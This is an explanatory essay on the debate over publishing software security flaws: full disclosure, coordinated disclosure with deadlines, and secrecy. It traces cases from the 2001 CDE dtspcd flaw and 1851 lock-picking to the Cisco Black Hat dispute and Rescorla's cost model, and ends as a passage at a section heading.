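# Full Disclosure, Secrecy and Deadlines: What the Evidence Shows About Publishing Security Flaws, and Whether It Applies to AI

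## How a software flaw is found, reported, fixed and made public

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone break its security, for example by reading files they have no right to or taking over the machine. Large programs contain many of them, and their finders include academics, hobbyists, employees of security firms, criminals and intelligence agencies. The software's maker needs to know about the flaw to fix it, but an attacker could use the same knowledge to break in. Security researchers, software companies and governments have argued for decades about whether finders should publish everything at once, keep quiet, or tell the maker in private and publish later.

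### The life of a flaw

A flaw begins when a programmer makes a mistake and ships it, usually without noticing. It may stay in the product for years before anybody finds it. The finder may then report it to the vendor, the company or project that maintains the software, and the vendor writes and releases a patch, a software change that removes the flaw. The public often learns of the flaw from the vendor's own announcement, but can also learn of it from a conference talk or a report of a break-in. *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates between finders and vendors, points out that comparing the program's old and new versions can also reveal the flaw. A publicly known flaw usually has a CVE number, an identifier from a shared list, so that everybody can be sure they mean the same one.

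An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a flaw. Finders often write one, called a proof of concept, to show that the flaw is real. Exploitation in the wild is the use of a flaw in real attacks. Plenty of published exploit code is never observed in an attack, and attackers often keep their own code private.

Mistaking published exploit code for an attack can badly distort a measurement. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, gathered dated public records on exploited flaws and found that one of their data collectors had recorded entries from Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploit code, as attacks. This error accounted for 40% of the exploitation dates in their first run. After they relabelled the entries, the number of apparent zero-days, or flaws exploited before public disclosure, fell from 458 to 86, and the final count was 69. Flaws exploited after disclosure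 are called n-days.

A patch protects users only once they install it, and the time between its release and installation is called the patch gap. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh examined three cases in *Windows of Vulnerability*, an early life-cycle model from 2000, and found that systems often stayed vulnerable long after a fix existed. CERT/CC describes installation as a diffusion across machines, each fixed at its own time.

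### Why the order of events matters

These events can happen in many orders. CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* lists six: the vendor learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, users have installed it, the public learns of the flaw, exploit code becomes public, and attacks occur. Only 120 of the 720 conceivable orders are possible, because the vendor must know about the flaw before it can fix it, and the fix must exist before users can install it. CERT/CC also assumes that the vendor learns of the flaw either before the public or right after, and that published exploit code alerts the public immediately, which leaves 70 orders.

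According to CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories*, in the best of the 70 histories the vendor learns of the flaw first, a fix follows, and users install it before the public learns of the flaw, exploit code appears and attacks begin. The worst history starts with attacks, followed by exploit code and public knowledge, and the vendor learns of the flaw only after that.

Ideally, users would install the fix before the public learns of the flaw, but people who run software on their own machines mostly install security patches because somebody tells them they need to. A vendor can get the fix installed before the public hears of the flaw if it runs the software itself as an online service or includes the fix in a routine update without mentioning it. Other vendors have to announce the flaw to get users to install the fix, and the announcement reaches attackers on the same day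 as users. Most of the dispute about disclosure is over what should happen before the announcement and how long it may be delayed.

*Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) examined 312 flaws and found that the vendor's fix came before publication for 266 of them, while publication came before any fix for 19. Publication before a fix was more common in Maven, a large repository of Java components that other programs build on. There, *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) traced 593 flaws and found 106 that appeared in the US National Vulnerability Database before a repaired release existed.

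Both counts cover only flaws with recorded dates, and many dates are missing. For the 3,758 exploited flaws that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined, public machine-readable sources gave a disclosure date for 98%, a patch date for 15.7%, and the date the vendor first heard of the flaw for none. That last date is needed to judge whether a vendor was slow.

### Three policies

*PACE* (2013) sorts the finder's options into full disclosure, coordinated disclosure and non-disclosure, and most later writers use some version of that division.

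Full disclosure means publishing all details of a flaw as soon as it is found, whether or not a patch exists. The details often include a proof of concept. In *A Mixed Methods Probe into the Direct Disclosure of Software Vulnerabilities*, Ruohonen, Hyrynsalmi and Leppänen summarize the usual rationale for full disclosure as the public's right to know.

Secrecy, or non-disclosure, means keeping a flaw from the public in the belief that publishing it would help attackers more than it would help users. The results are hard to study because, as CERT/CC observes, the flaws are hidden by definition.

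Coordinated disclosure means reporting the flaw privately to the vendor and publishing later, usually once a patch is out. Many finders set a disclosure deadline, counted in days from the report, when they will publish even if the vendor has not fixed the flaw. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) describes 90 days as the baseline the industry has converged on, and Google's Project Zero team and the AI company Anthropic are among the finders that have published their own deadlines. Governments also support coordinated disclosure. In July 2026, American, Japanese and Dutch agencies jointly issued CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026).

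Disclosure can also be partial. A vendor may warn only its own customers, or a finder may publish enough for users to protect themselves but withhold the proof of concept.

A case can also start under one policy and finish under another. Ruohonen and colleagues reproduce a finder's log from 2011 in which this happened within two months. The finder discovered a bug on 10 October and contacted the vendor the next day. The vendor replied at once and asked for the proof of concept. It shipped an update on 9 November, but the proof of concept still worked. A month later, having heard nothing more, the finder published the code.

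### One flaw, from first report to last patch

CVE-2001-0803 is an old but unusually well-documented flaw. It was in the Common Desktop Environment (CDE), a graphical desktop that many Unix vendors shipped with their operating systems. One of CDE's background services accepted network connections and ran with full administrator rights, and a mistake in it let a remote attacker take over the machine. Products from Sun, IBM, SGI, Caldera and others had the same flaw because they were built on the same code.

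Chris Spencer of Internet Security Systems (ISS), a security firm, found the flaw in the autumn of 2001. CERT/CC's entry on it, *Common Desktop Environment (CDE) Subprocess Control Service dtspcd contains buffer overflow* (2001), lists 29 October as the date Sun, Hewlett-Packard (HP), IBM, SGI and Compaq received notice. ISS team leader Dan Ingevaldson said in a news story of the time, IT World Canada's *ISS*, that the firm had planned to give the companies 45 days and publish in mid-December.

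The plan lasted eight days. On 6 November Caldera finished its patch and announced it on Bugtraq, a public mailing list for security specialists. The notice, *Open UNIX, UnixWare 7* (2001), identified the faulty component, thanked Spencer and cited the draft advisory that ISS and CERT/CC had not yet released. On 12 November ISS stopped waiting and published its warning, ISS X-Force's *Multi-Vendor Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in CDE Subprocess Control Service* (2001), complaining that the flaw had become public before most vendors could make patches available.

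The official patch dates in the table come from the vendors' own bulletins, except for SGI's, which comes from *Multiple Vendor CDE dtspcd Process Buffer Overflow* (2001) by CIAC, the US Energy Department's incident centre.

| Vendor | Official patch | Days after 29 October | Days after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caldera | 6 November 2001 | 8 | 0 |
| SGI | 3 December 2001 | 35 | 27 |
| Sun | 8 January 2002 | 71 | 63 |
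| HP | 16 January 2002 | 79 | 71 |
| Compaq | 17 April 2002 | 170 | 162 |

Some of these numbers are easy to misread. Compaq could not reproduce the problem on its systems and changed the code as a precaution, so its 162 days may not have exposed anyone. HP first issued its bulletin on 12 November, and it had temporary fix files on a server before the official patches arrived in January. People who compile databases of patch times make many choices about which date to count, and anyone who used the bulletin's first date here would credit HP with a fix in six days instead of 71.

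Until 6 November, users of affected systems had no way of knowing that they were exposed to anyone who had found the flaw independently. Caldera's notice then made the flaw public. Caldera's customers could fix the flaw that day, but customers of Sun, HP and SGI had no official patch for it.

On 12 November, CERT/CC's *CERT Advisory CA-2001-31 Buffer Overflow in CDE Subprocess Control Service* (2001) recommended that administrators block outside access to the service until patches came. This gave a defence to any administrator who read the advisory and could do without outside connections to the service. Without some public warning, they would have had no reason to look for the problem.

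IBM had issued fixes for the flaw around April 1999 and thought the problem was solved. After the publicity, its engineers looked again and found that the fixes did not close the hole, according to a revision of the CERT/CC advisory. Customers who had installed them had remained vulnerable.

From November onwards, CERT/CC received reports of people scanning the internet for the service. On 14 January 2002, six days after Sun released its patch, *CERT Advisory CA-2002-01 Exploitation of Vulnerability in CDE Subprocess Control Service* (2002) confirmed attacks on Solaris, Sun's operating system. The first break-ins may have come earlier, but by that date at the latest, Solaris users had to install the patch before attackers reached them.

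Caldera may not deserve the blame, because the 45 days would have run out on 13 December, and at the pace Sun and HP actually kept, both would still have been weeks from an official patch. Without the publicity, they might have been even slower.

### Hidden designs and hidden flaws

"Security through obscurity" is the usual insult for relying on attackers not knowing how a system works or where its flaws are. The phrase covers two practices, and the CDE case involved both. The first is restricting access to source code, which makes the design harder to study and undiscovered flaws harder to find. The Open Group, the consortium that maintained CDE, supplied the source code to companies that took out a licence. The second is keeping quiet about a particular flaw that the vendor already knows about. SGI told customers that it "does not disclose, discuss or confirm vulnerabilities" until it had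 finished investigating and had any necessary patches ready.

Arguments against hiding a design are not necessarily arguments against hiding a flaw. Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule about designs, holds that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Someone can accept it completely and still think a vendor should have a few weeks to fix a flaw before it is made public. For example, an open-source project that takes security reports in private publishes its code but keeps unpatched flaws secret for a while. Coordinated disclosure always involves some secrecy about flaws, but it differs from the policy of secrecy because the finder intends the secrecy to end.

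### Where the positions part

People draw opposite lessons from cases like CVE-2001-0803, and much of their disagreement is about facts. They disagree about whether Caldera's notice made Sun and HP work faster than ISS's private report alone would have, and whether publication generally speeds up vendors. They also disagree about whether publication leads to more attacks. The scanning began after the flaw became public, but a single case cannot show how much of it would have happened without publication.

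People who disclose a flaw also decide how much technical detail to publish. In November 2001, IT World Canada reported that experts who knew the flaw did not plan to publish the attack sequence, but by January 2002 somebody had a working exploit for Solaris. Withholding the details may have protected users for several weeks, if it protected them at all.

The last is rediscovery, when a second party independently finds the same flaw. CERT/CC received its first report of this flaw in March 1999, more than two and a half years before Spencer's. Silence may protect users for a long time if such cases are rare, but if they are typical, a finder who keeps quiet should expect others to find the flaw too.

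## The case for publishing everything at once

People were arguing about full disclosure long before software existed. In July 1851, during the Great Exhibition in London, the American locksmith A. C. Hobbs picked a lock made by the famous English firm Chubb on the door of a Westminster strong-room. It took him 25 minutes, in front of eleven witnesses. He then opened a padlock that another famous maker, Bramah, had kept in its shop window for years with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could open it. This took him 51 hours over 16 days, and the arbitrators awarded him the money.

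In 1853 Hobbs and Dodd, in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, called it a fallacy that discussing lock-picking openly would teach thieves how to do it. "Rogues are very keen in their profession," they wrote, and had known about lock-picking long before locksmiths discussed it, while the owners of the locks had not. Hobbs and Dodd compared the debate to the scandal over London milk. Timid readers had feared that exposing how dealers adulterated milk would teach the trick, but the milkmen already knew it, and customers learned to be careful.

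The publicity led manufacturers to change their locks. Chubb added teeth and notches to its mechanism to block Hobbs's method. Bramah took its forty-year-old padlock apart, found iron parts where its newer locks had steel, and told the book's publisher that it had corrected this and several other defects. Bramah also wanted more disclosure, complaining that it could not learn how Hobbs had done it because nobody had watched him work.

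Other details in the book fit its argument less well. It reprints an 1852 magazine article whose writer noted that the *Encyclopædia Britannica* had explained the method nearly twenty years earlier. The writer thought it fortunate that very few people had noticed, and complained that Hobbs had now taught the method to every lock-picker in England with the tools and skill to use it. If the writer was right, many rogues had not already known it. The lockmakers had not reacted to the encyclopaedia either, so it was probably the public humiliation that moved them. Hobbs also had a rival lock to promote. And in a footnote about a new lock by Edmund Denison, the book mentions that a skilled thief could make a false key by a method "which, for obvious reasons, it is not advisable to publish."

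### What Kerckhoffs's principle covers

Advocates of openness often cite Kerckhoffs's principle, that only a cipher's key should need to be secret. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a language teacher in Paris, set it out in *La cryptographie militaire* in 1883, as the second of six requirements for a military cipher. He was thinking of the tables, code dictionaries and mechanical devices that everybody using a system needs. If too many people hold them, any battle that one of those people fights in could compromise the whole system. He therefore rejected the French army's code dictionary. He even rejected an Austrian officer's device that he thought practically unbreakable, because it depended on secrecy. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

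Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, draws from this the more general rule that a system should have few secrets, and that they should be easy to replace, because any secret is a potential point of failure. An army can change a key much more easily than it can replace a captured codebook that every regiment uses.

Unlike a key, an unpatched software flaw is a secret that nobody chose to rely on and nobody can replace until the vendor has written a patch. The product already fails Kerckhoffs's standard, because its security depends on keeping something other than the key secret. But that doesn't settle when to publish the flaw. In *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity* (2002), the security writer Bruce Schneier, usually counted among the defenders of full disclosure, treats actual publication as a separate decision.

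Kerckhoffs did publish attacks. The same article announced a new way to break the most widely used ciphers of one major type, and he insisted that exposing weaknesses France's enemies could exploit did not make him a bad citizen. He thought the army would go on using bad ciphers until somebody showed how bad they were. This reason had little to do with the second requirement.

### Bugtraq's complaint about CERT

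Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list in late 1993 for much the same reasons. Since 1988, people had been sending the flaws they found to CERT (later CERT/CC), which verified them, alerted the vendors and published the details once a fix was available. Schneier (2001) argues in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* that because CERT would not publish before there was a fix, vendors had no reason to hurry, and many flaws stayed open for years. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public.

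Littlefield (1994) made the complaint on the list itself, in *Security through obscurity, etc*. He wrote that he and his colleagues never heard "a peep" from CERT about a bug until a break-in at their own site revealed it, or until CERT announced a vendor's fix "months/years later". He preferred the practice of 8lgm, a group that published full details of the flaws it found. He conceded that an 8lgm announcement meant a scramble to disable or work around the faulty program, but wrote that "at least I know if my systems are vulnerable."

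flyingpenguin's *The Beginning Wasn't Full-Disclosure*, a sceptical history of the movement, reproduces an opposing message from the same month by a man who had reported a flaw through CERT. He asked for "a little patience" so that the corrected code could spread and administrators in distant places could put up defences. He also pointed out that other vendors might have made the same mistake, as happened seven years later with the CDE flaw. Littlefield was an administrator who read Bugtraq and could switch a program off the same day, while this man was thinking of administrators who would hear about the problem weeks later.

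These messages show that by 1994 some of the people CERT's silence was supposed to protect did not want it. The messages come from annoyed customers, so they cannot establish how long vendors typically took.

Bugtraq returned in August 2026, when the researcher Jonathan Brossard relaunched it at the DEF CON hacker conference. The announcement quotes DEF CON's founder, Jeff Moss: "I believe the bug belongs to the finder" (Bugtraq, 2026). This is a claim about who has the right to decide, and someone could accept it and still think most finders should wait. Schneier and Elias Levy, Bugtraq's long-time moderator, mostly argued from consequences instead.

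### Danger multiplied by time

Schneier's 2001 essay, a reply to Microsoft's Scott Culp, models the danger from a flaw as a curve over time. The danger rises as more people learn of the flaw, rises steeply once somebody writes an easy-to-use attack tool, and falls after the patch, though never to zero. Schneier calls the area under the curve the window of exposure, and he thinks both sides of the dispute want to minimize it. Advocates of secrecy try to keep the danger low, while advocates of publication accept greater danger in the hope that it will last a much shorter time.

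In this model, publication that makes a flaw five times as dangerous is worthwhile only if it cuts the time to a fix to less than a fifth of what it would have been. Schneier also says that an attack tool raises the danger "by orders of magnitude". If that means a hundredfold, a flaw that the vendor would otherwise have fixed in a year would need a fix within four days. This estimate is rough, because attackers need time to write the tool and users take time to install the patch. But it suggests that full disclosure is justified only if it speeds up fixes more than modestly, at least where attackers did not already know about the flaw.

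### Attackers may already know

Levy (2001), in *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil*, argued that attackers often exploit flaws without needing published details. Critics had blamed the security firm eEye for Code Red, a worm (a self-spreading program) that attacked Microsoft's IIS web server in the summer of 2001, because eEye had published a detailed advisory on the flaw it used. Levy replied that Code Red was based on an earlier worm, which had exploited another IIS flaw whose details nobody had made public. Secrecy had not stopped that worm's author, but it had left most makers of vulnerability scanners and intrusion detectors without the information they needed, and few had updated their products to detect the flaw.

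Levy also doubted that anybody could keep such secrets within a trusted circle of vendors and security firms. He named three flaws that had leaked to the underground from groups smaller than the one under discussion. He added that any attacker with a business name, a post-office box and a website could pay $2,500 a year to join the alliance through which CERT gave early warnings.

But he conceded that the announcement of the flaw had triggered Code Red. He denied that eEye's details had helped, since the worm used a different and more sophisticated method, and he thought Microsoft's own advisory was just as likely to have prompted it. This is a reasonable defence of eEye but a poor argument for immediate publication, because if news of a flaw alone can set off a worm, there is a strong reason to have the patch ready before the news gets out.

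A reader calling himself Foolish Jordan put the general objection well in a comment on Schneier's later essay *Debating Full Disclosure* (2007). Sometimes nobody seems to be using a hole until a researcher describes it, and then a teenager writes some code and causes havoc until the vendor rushes out a patch. Another reader asked how anyone could know that nobody was using it, since a professional might be robbing a single bank that would keep quiet about it. Both readers have a point. Some attackers may know about a flaw before it is published, but that doesn't mean they all do, and publication tells everybody. How much harm this adds depends largely on how common rediscovery is, which researchers have since tried to measure.

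### Vendors act when they are embarrassed

*Debating Full Disclosure* argues mainly from incentives. A flaw in a product harms the customers far more than the company, so the company treats it mainly as a public-relations problem, and Schneier's remedy is to make that problem worse. He says that vendors at first ignored flaws that researchers reported privately. When researchers then announced that a flaw existed but withheld the details, vendors called it "theoretical". Vendors started fixing flaws only after researchers published everything.

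He had given an example in 2001. Niels Ferguson had found a flaw in Intel's system for encrypting digital video, but withheld the details because he feared prosecution under American copyright law. Intel dismissed the flaw as theoretical and said the system was still secure. Outsiders had no way to tell who was right. Schneier wanted researchers to write demonstration code for the same reason. Such code also lets people check whether a patch works.

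Ben Liddicott, a reader of the 2007 essay, disputed its economics. He argued that if customers care about security, they will pay less for insecure software, and the vendor will lose money. Customers can do this only if they can tell which products are insecure. Liddicott acknowledged that the vendor knows more about that than they do, and publishing flaws is one way to inform customers.

A better objection is that the threat of publication may have the same effect as publication. Schneier more or less agrees. He called private notice followed by publication a good idea, but "only as long as full disclosure is the threat". In 2001 he had already said that he would like researchers to warn the vendor, announce that they will publish in a few weeks, and then do so. He also thought it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to distribute easy-to-use exploits. So the best-known defender of full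 disclosure did not recommend publishing everything at once, and his argument from incentives supports setting a deadline that vendors believe in.

Defenders of immediate publication can reply with a point from another reader, nedu, who warned that once private reporting becomes the norm, judges will regard anyone who publishes without notice as irresponsible, and the threat of publication after a deadline will weaken. On this view, some people must keep practising full disclosure to make other people's threats credible. That is plausible, but it requires only occasional publication, presumably against vendors who have ignored a report.

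Marcus Ranum, who wrote against disclosure in the same exchange, held that the pressure from years of disclosure had not made things better. Pat Cahalan, a sympathetic reader, replied that it had at least forced companies to fix individual flaws, even if they had not begun to write secure software in the first place. Recollections from the 1990s can't settle whether publication makes companies fix flaws faster, but later studies have measured this.

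### Users can act only on what they know

Littlefield wanted to know whether his systems were vulnerable, and publication would help him find out even if it never made vendors patch faster. Some people could then protect themselves by switching off a service, blocking access to it or buying something else. Schneier wrote in 2001 that somebody who is unaware of a known flaw is making security decisions "with substandard data".

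He came back to the point in *Internet Shield* (2003) with another example from locks. Insiders and criminals had long known of a weakness in master-key systems, where one key opens many doors, but the public had not. Because locksmiths kept the weakness to themselves, building owners could not weigh the convenience against the risk. Many might have decided to do without a master key, even if no better design had been available.

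But not all users can act on a warning. A hospital that needs the faulty service all day can't switch it off, and most people who use computers at home will never see the warning. Publishing a flaw before there is a patch exposes these users to more attackers without helping them. Schneier made an exception for critical systems such as air traffic control, where he thought it wrong to publish flaws that nobody can easily fix and that would cause serious harm if exploited. The same reasoning seems to apply to other systems, because when a flaw has neither a patch nor a workaround, telling users about it gives them little except the option to stop using the product.

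### The field learns from published mistakes

Programmers and designers also need to know how other people's systems failed. Schneier argued in 2001 that without publication they would go on making the same mistakes "over and over". *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous* (Bellovin and Bush, 2002) describes a case in which silence seems to have done harm. The domain name system, which translates names such as those of websites into numerical addresses, could be used to break into computers. Attackers knew about the problem long before most defenders did, and Bellovin and Bush think this probably delayed the development of cryptographic protection for the system.

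Schneier limited this argument in a 2002 essay. He thought publication was so valuable in cryptography because many capable people are willing to examine each other's systems, and because others on the same side are building similar systems and can learn from the results. He did not want the government to publish its missile-guidance algorithms, because few friendly readers could use them but some enemies could.

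Most software meets both conditions, so the argument for publishing its flaws at some point is strong. But programmers can learn the same lesson after the flaw is patched. A programmer who reads in June about a mistake found in March has lost very little, and the delay may have spared the program's users a good deal of harm. The domain-name case shows the harm of leaving most defenders uninformed for a long time, but not that a delay of a few weeks would have mattered.

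### HAWK, where there was nobody to protect

None of these objections applied in the 2026 case of HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. Digital signatures prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. A team that included researchers in Leiden had entered HAWK in a selection process run by NIST, the US standards agency. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened the scheme. The company's researchers had found the attack with their AI model Claude Mythos Preview in about 60 hours and for roughly $100,000, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026).

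The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, as the Chinese news site DoNews reported in *Claude发现HAWK后量子签名漏洞致其退出NIST标准*. Nobody had deployed it. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes it as an experimental system, and Anthropic said that the attack affected no systems in production.

Keeping the attack secret would have protected no one, because no one's signatures depended on HAWK. Secrecy could have done harm later if NIST had made the scheme a standard and people had begun to use it. The selection process is also meant to find weaknesses. Several earlier candidates had failed before standardisation, one of them after about an hour's work on a laptop. Both of Schneier's conditions held, and the remedy was complete within a day because people only had to avoid using the scheme.

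Anthropic's next results in this area were a slightly less clear case for publishing at once, because this time users could be harmed. On 30 November the company published papers on a theoretical quantum attack against ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two encryption standards that organisations are already adopting. Rumours had circulated among cryptographers for days beforehand, according to News Wire's *Anthropic AI finds theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026). The attack needs a quantum computer that does not yet exist, and Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that it weakens the underlying mathematics only slightly. Publishing still carried little risk, since users and standards bodies have time to respond.

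Most software flaws are in programs already running on people's machines, and an attacker needs only an ordinary computer and a working exploit. The vendor can't quickly withdraw the product. Sun's customers, for example, still needed Solaris for their daily work while they waited for the CDE patch.

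## The case for keeping flaws secret

Defenders of secrecy talk most about the customers with the most to lose from publication, those who can neither patch a program nor stop using it. Hardly any of these defenders want total silence. Some would withhold only the instructions for an attack, while others would keep the flaw itself secret even after the vendor had a patch ready.

### Microsoft and "information anarchy"

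Five worms spread through Windows, Linux and Solaris machines in the year before October 2001 and did billions of dollars of damage. That month Scott Culp, manager of the Microsoft Security Response Center, accused security researchers of helping the people who wrote the worms. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) used "information anarchy" to mean publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting a flaw without regard to how people might use them. He wrote that such instructions had been widely available for every flaw the worms used. The worms also copied the published techniques, sometimes down to the file names and the code.

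Culp thought administrators could protect themselves without exploits, just as people can take an aspirin without knowing what causes a headache. He also did not think exploits frightened users into patching. Few people had installed the fixes, even though they had existed for as much as a year before some of the worms struck. He warned that vendors would stop discussing flaws if open discussion always led to attacks.

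His fairly mild remedy was coordinated disclosure with the technical details permanently withheld. He thought finders should wait for the patch, then publish only which products had the flaw, what damage an attacker could do and how users could protect themselves.

Identical code is good evidence that publication helped some of the worm writers. "Every one" may be too strong, because Levy maintained that Code Red used a different method from the one eEye had published. The aspirin comparison also assumes that the patch works. IBM's customers in the CDE case had installed fixes that did not close the hole, and a working exploit would have been one way to find out. At the time, eWeek's editorial *Killing the Messenger* accused Microsoft of blaming others for its own mistakes. Culp had anticipated this charge, arguing that all complex software has flaws, which makes it more important to handle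 them carefully.

### Arming the unskilled

Marcus Ranum, who had written one of the first commercial firewalls, made the charge more harshly in his July 2000 keynote at Black Hat, a conference full of people who published flaws. His slides were titled *Script Kiddiez Suck* (2000). "Script kiddie," a term Ranum says he coined, means an attacker who knows little about security but downloads other people's tools and runs them until one works. Lemos (2000) reported him saying that full disclosure was "creating armies and armies of script kiddies."

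Ranum set out the argument in *The Network Police Blotter* (October 2000), a column for system administrators in *;login:*. He disputed the claim by advocates of publication that attackers already knew about the flaws. The people announcing flaws had often discovered them, he argued, so at most a few attackers could have known beforehand, whereas thousands knew once somebody published a tool. Even a diligent administrator could not watch Bugtraq day and night, and most were not diligent. A survey by Dan Farmer had found documented holes in the web servers of more than 60% of internet sites. Ranum also doubted that programmers learned much from another example, since most of the flaws attackers were exploiting were of types that had been well known for years.

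He also wanted vendors held accountable for knowingly selling unsafe products, as a carmaker would be if its cars tended to catch fire.

In a later set of slides, *Script Kiddiez Suck: V2.0*, Ranum described his ideal arrangement. The finder tells the vendor, who writes a patch, watches for signs that somebody else has found the flaw, and releases the patch only if attacks begin. Ranum saw that finders would gain nothing from this. It also depends on the vendor noticing the attacks, and the first victims would be people whom an existing patch could have protected. Ranum expected the whole problem to disappear within five years anyway, as software began to update itself.

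The best-known reply came from Weld Pond, a researcher at the security firm @stake. *Full Disclosure?* (Heiser, 2001) quotes him as saying that without full disclosure "something far worse" would replace the script kiddies: attackers who could find their own flaws or buy them. But those attackers exist either way, so Pond's reply works only if the nuisance of script kiddies makes people close holes that more dangerous attackers would otherwise use. Heiser sided with Ranum, but complained that neither camp had done any economic research, and guessed that full disclosure and complete secrecy were both terribly costly.

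Ranum (2007), in *The Vulnerability Disclosure Game*, wrote that ten years of disclosure had produced little besides a grey market in exploits and free publicity for security firms. He admitted that Microsoft and Oracle had spent huge sums on security, but the rate of new flaws looked "pretty much a constant" to him. He gave no figures. Even a constant rate would prove little, because nobody knows what the rate would have been without pressure from disclosure, and people wrote far more software over those years, so there was more to search for flaws.

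### Cisco goes to court

Culp and Ranum tried to persuade finders to keep quiet, but in July 2005 Cisco, which makes internet routers, used the law to try to silence one. Michael Lynn worked for ISS, the firm that had found the CDE flaw, and was due to speak at Black Hat about taking control of Cisco routers remotely. Jeff Moss, who ran the conference, explains in *Implications of the Lynn Cisco Research, and Moving Forward* (2005) that Lynn was the first to prove that attackers could reliably take over a router through a known kind of flaw, and that he did not reveal a new one.

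ISS had approved the talk but withdrew it at the last minute. Cisco's representatives tore about 20 pages out of the conference books, according to eWeek's *Cisco Suit Settled but Debate Rages* (2005). Lynn resigned from ISS and gave the talk anyway to a packed hall. Cisco and ISS sued him and Black Hat the same day for copyright infringement, breach of contract and misappropriation of trade secrets.

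Cisco's *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005) made much the same distinction as Culp. Cisco said it objected to how Lynn had made the flaw public, not to his finding it, and that it had prepared another talk with ISS that covered the flaw without helping anyone exploit it. Lynn's lawyer, Granick (2005), disputes in *An Insider's View of 'Ciscogate'* that Lynn's talk gave attackers much help. Granick writes that, by Lynn's account, Cisco employees who checked his material could not build an exploit from it. Cisco had already fixed the flaw he used, but Lynn complained that many customers had not upgraded because Cisco had not told them why they needed to.

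The trade-secret claim raised the question whether a company can own the knowledge that its product is defective. Granick doubted that any court would say it can, and asked readers to imagine a carmaker keeping it secret that a model explodes when hit from behind. California law also treats reverse engineering as a proper way to learn a trade secret, though Cisco's licence forbade it. No judge ruled on these questions, because the parties settled within about a day. Lynn and Black Hat accepted a permanent injunction against distributing the slides, the video or Cisco's code. SC Magazine's *Cisco researcher quits to expose critical IOS flaws* reported that Lynn also had to name the people he had disclosed the presentation to, apart from those who had only attended the session.

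Cisco promised its customers a security advisory within a day of the settlement. Moss says that thousands of routers have been patched since the talk and would otherwise have stayed vulnerable, but he was a defendant, not a neutral observer, and he could not know what would have happened without the talk. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, objected more generally, telling eWeek that criminals reverse engineer software whether or not it is legal. An injunction restrains researchers who obey courts, but not the criminals Cisco's customers had to fear.

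### Rescorla's calculation

The most rigorous argument for keeping flaws secret is also an argument against coordinated disclosure. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, assumes that the finder reports the flaw privately and that the vendor announces it and releases the patch together. Attackers learn of the flaw that day, and because many users are slow to patch, a wave of break-ins follows, which Rescorla calls public exploitation.

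If the finder says nothing, an attacker may discover the flaw later. A small group then exploits it privately until somebody notices. The vendor patches it, and the public wave of attacks follows as before. But attackers may never find the flaw, in which case it does no harm. The resulting break-ins are as follows.

| | Attackers never find the flaw | Attackers find the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Finder reports it | public | public |
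| Finder keeps quiet | none | private + public |

If p is the probability that attackers find the flaw independently, reporting reduces the expected damage only when

p × (private + public) > public.

If private exploitation does a quarter as much damage as the public wave, reporting the flaw makes sense only if p exceeds 80%.

To estimate p, Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order. The chance that somebody finds any particular flaw is then at most the share of the program's flaws that people ever find. If the program has an enormous number of flaws, that share is tiny. If people are using up the supply of flaws, the rate of discovery should fall as the program ages. Rescorla used a public database to look for such a fall in four operating systems. He found no reliable sign of it, so he could not rule out that the supply was practically endless. If it is, p is close to zero,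 and each report causes a wave of attacks while preventing almost none.

Rescorla then tried assumptions more favourable to reporting. The fastest depletion he could get from the data gave flaws a half-life of about two and a half years (three and a half in another passage of the paper). Even if attackers eventually find every flaw, so that p is 1, reporting has a drawback, because most people would rather suffer an attack later than now. Rescorla discounted future damage by 3% to 12% a year, as economists do, which made it worth 89% to 66% of the same damage today. To justify reporting, private exploitation would therefore have to add 12% to the damage at the lower rate, or 52% at the higher.

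Rescorla thought even 12% was unlikely, because administrators would notice any large number of break-ins, and one estimate was that such secrets leaked after about a month. That seems too confident. He conceded that attackers with a private exploit choose more valuable targets, and a spy in one ministry's network could easily do more damage than hundreds of script kiddies. Arnold Reinhold, whom Rescorla quotes in a mailing-list discussion of the paper (2004), objected that organised criminals and hostile governments were probably stockpiling flaws for later use.

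The result depends on how often attackers rediscover flaws, how much damage they do before anyone notices, how fast users patch, and how much people value a delay. Patching speed may matter most when applying the argument today. Rescorla himself wrote that automatic updates would shrink the wave of attacks after disclosure and make disclosure more attractive. If updates made that wave no worse than the private phase, p would only have to exceed 50% for disclosure to be worthwhile.

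Critics usually dispute the assumption that flaws are found in random order. Thor Lancelot Simon (2004) wrote in the same discussion that, in his experience, other people were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla answered that the question was open and had received too little study. In a later dissertation on the operating system OpenBSD, Ozment found a falling rate of discovery and strong anecdotal evidence of rediscovery.

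The calculation also leaves out any pressure publication puts on vendors to write safer software, because Rescorla knew of no good data on it. He exempted research into new kinds of flaw, which can lead to general defences. He cautiously recommended spending somewhat less effort on finding routine flaws and more on patching and recovery.

### Does a closed design help?

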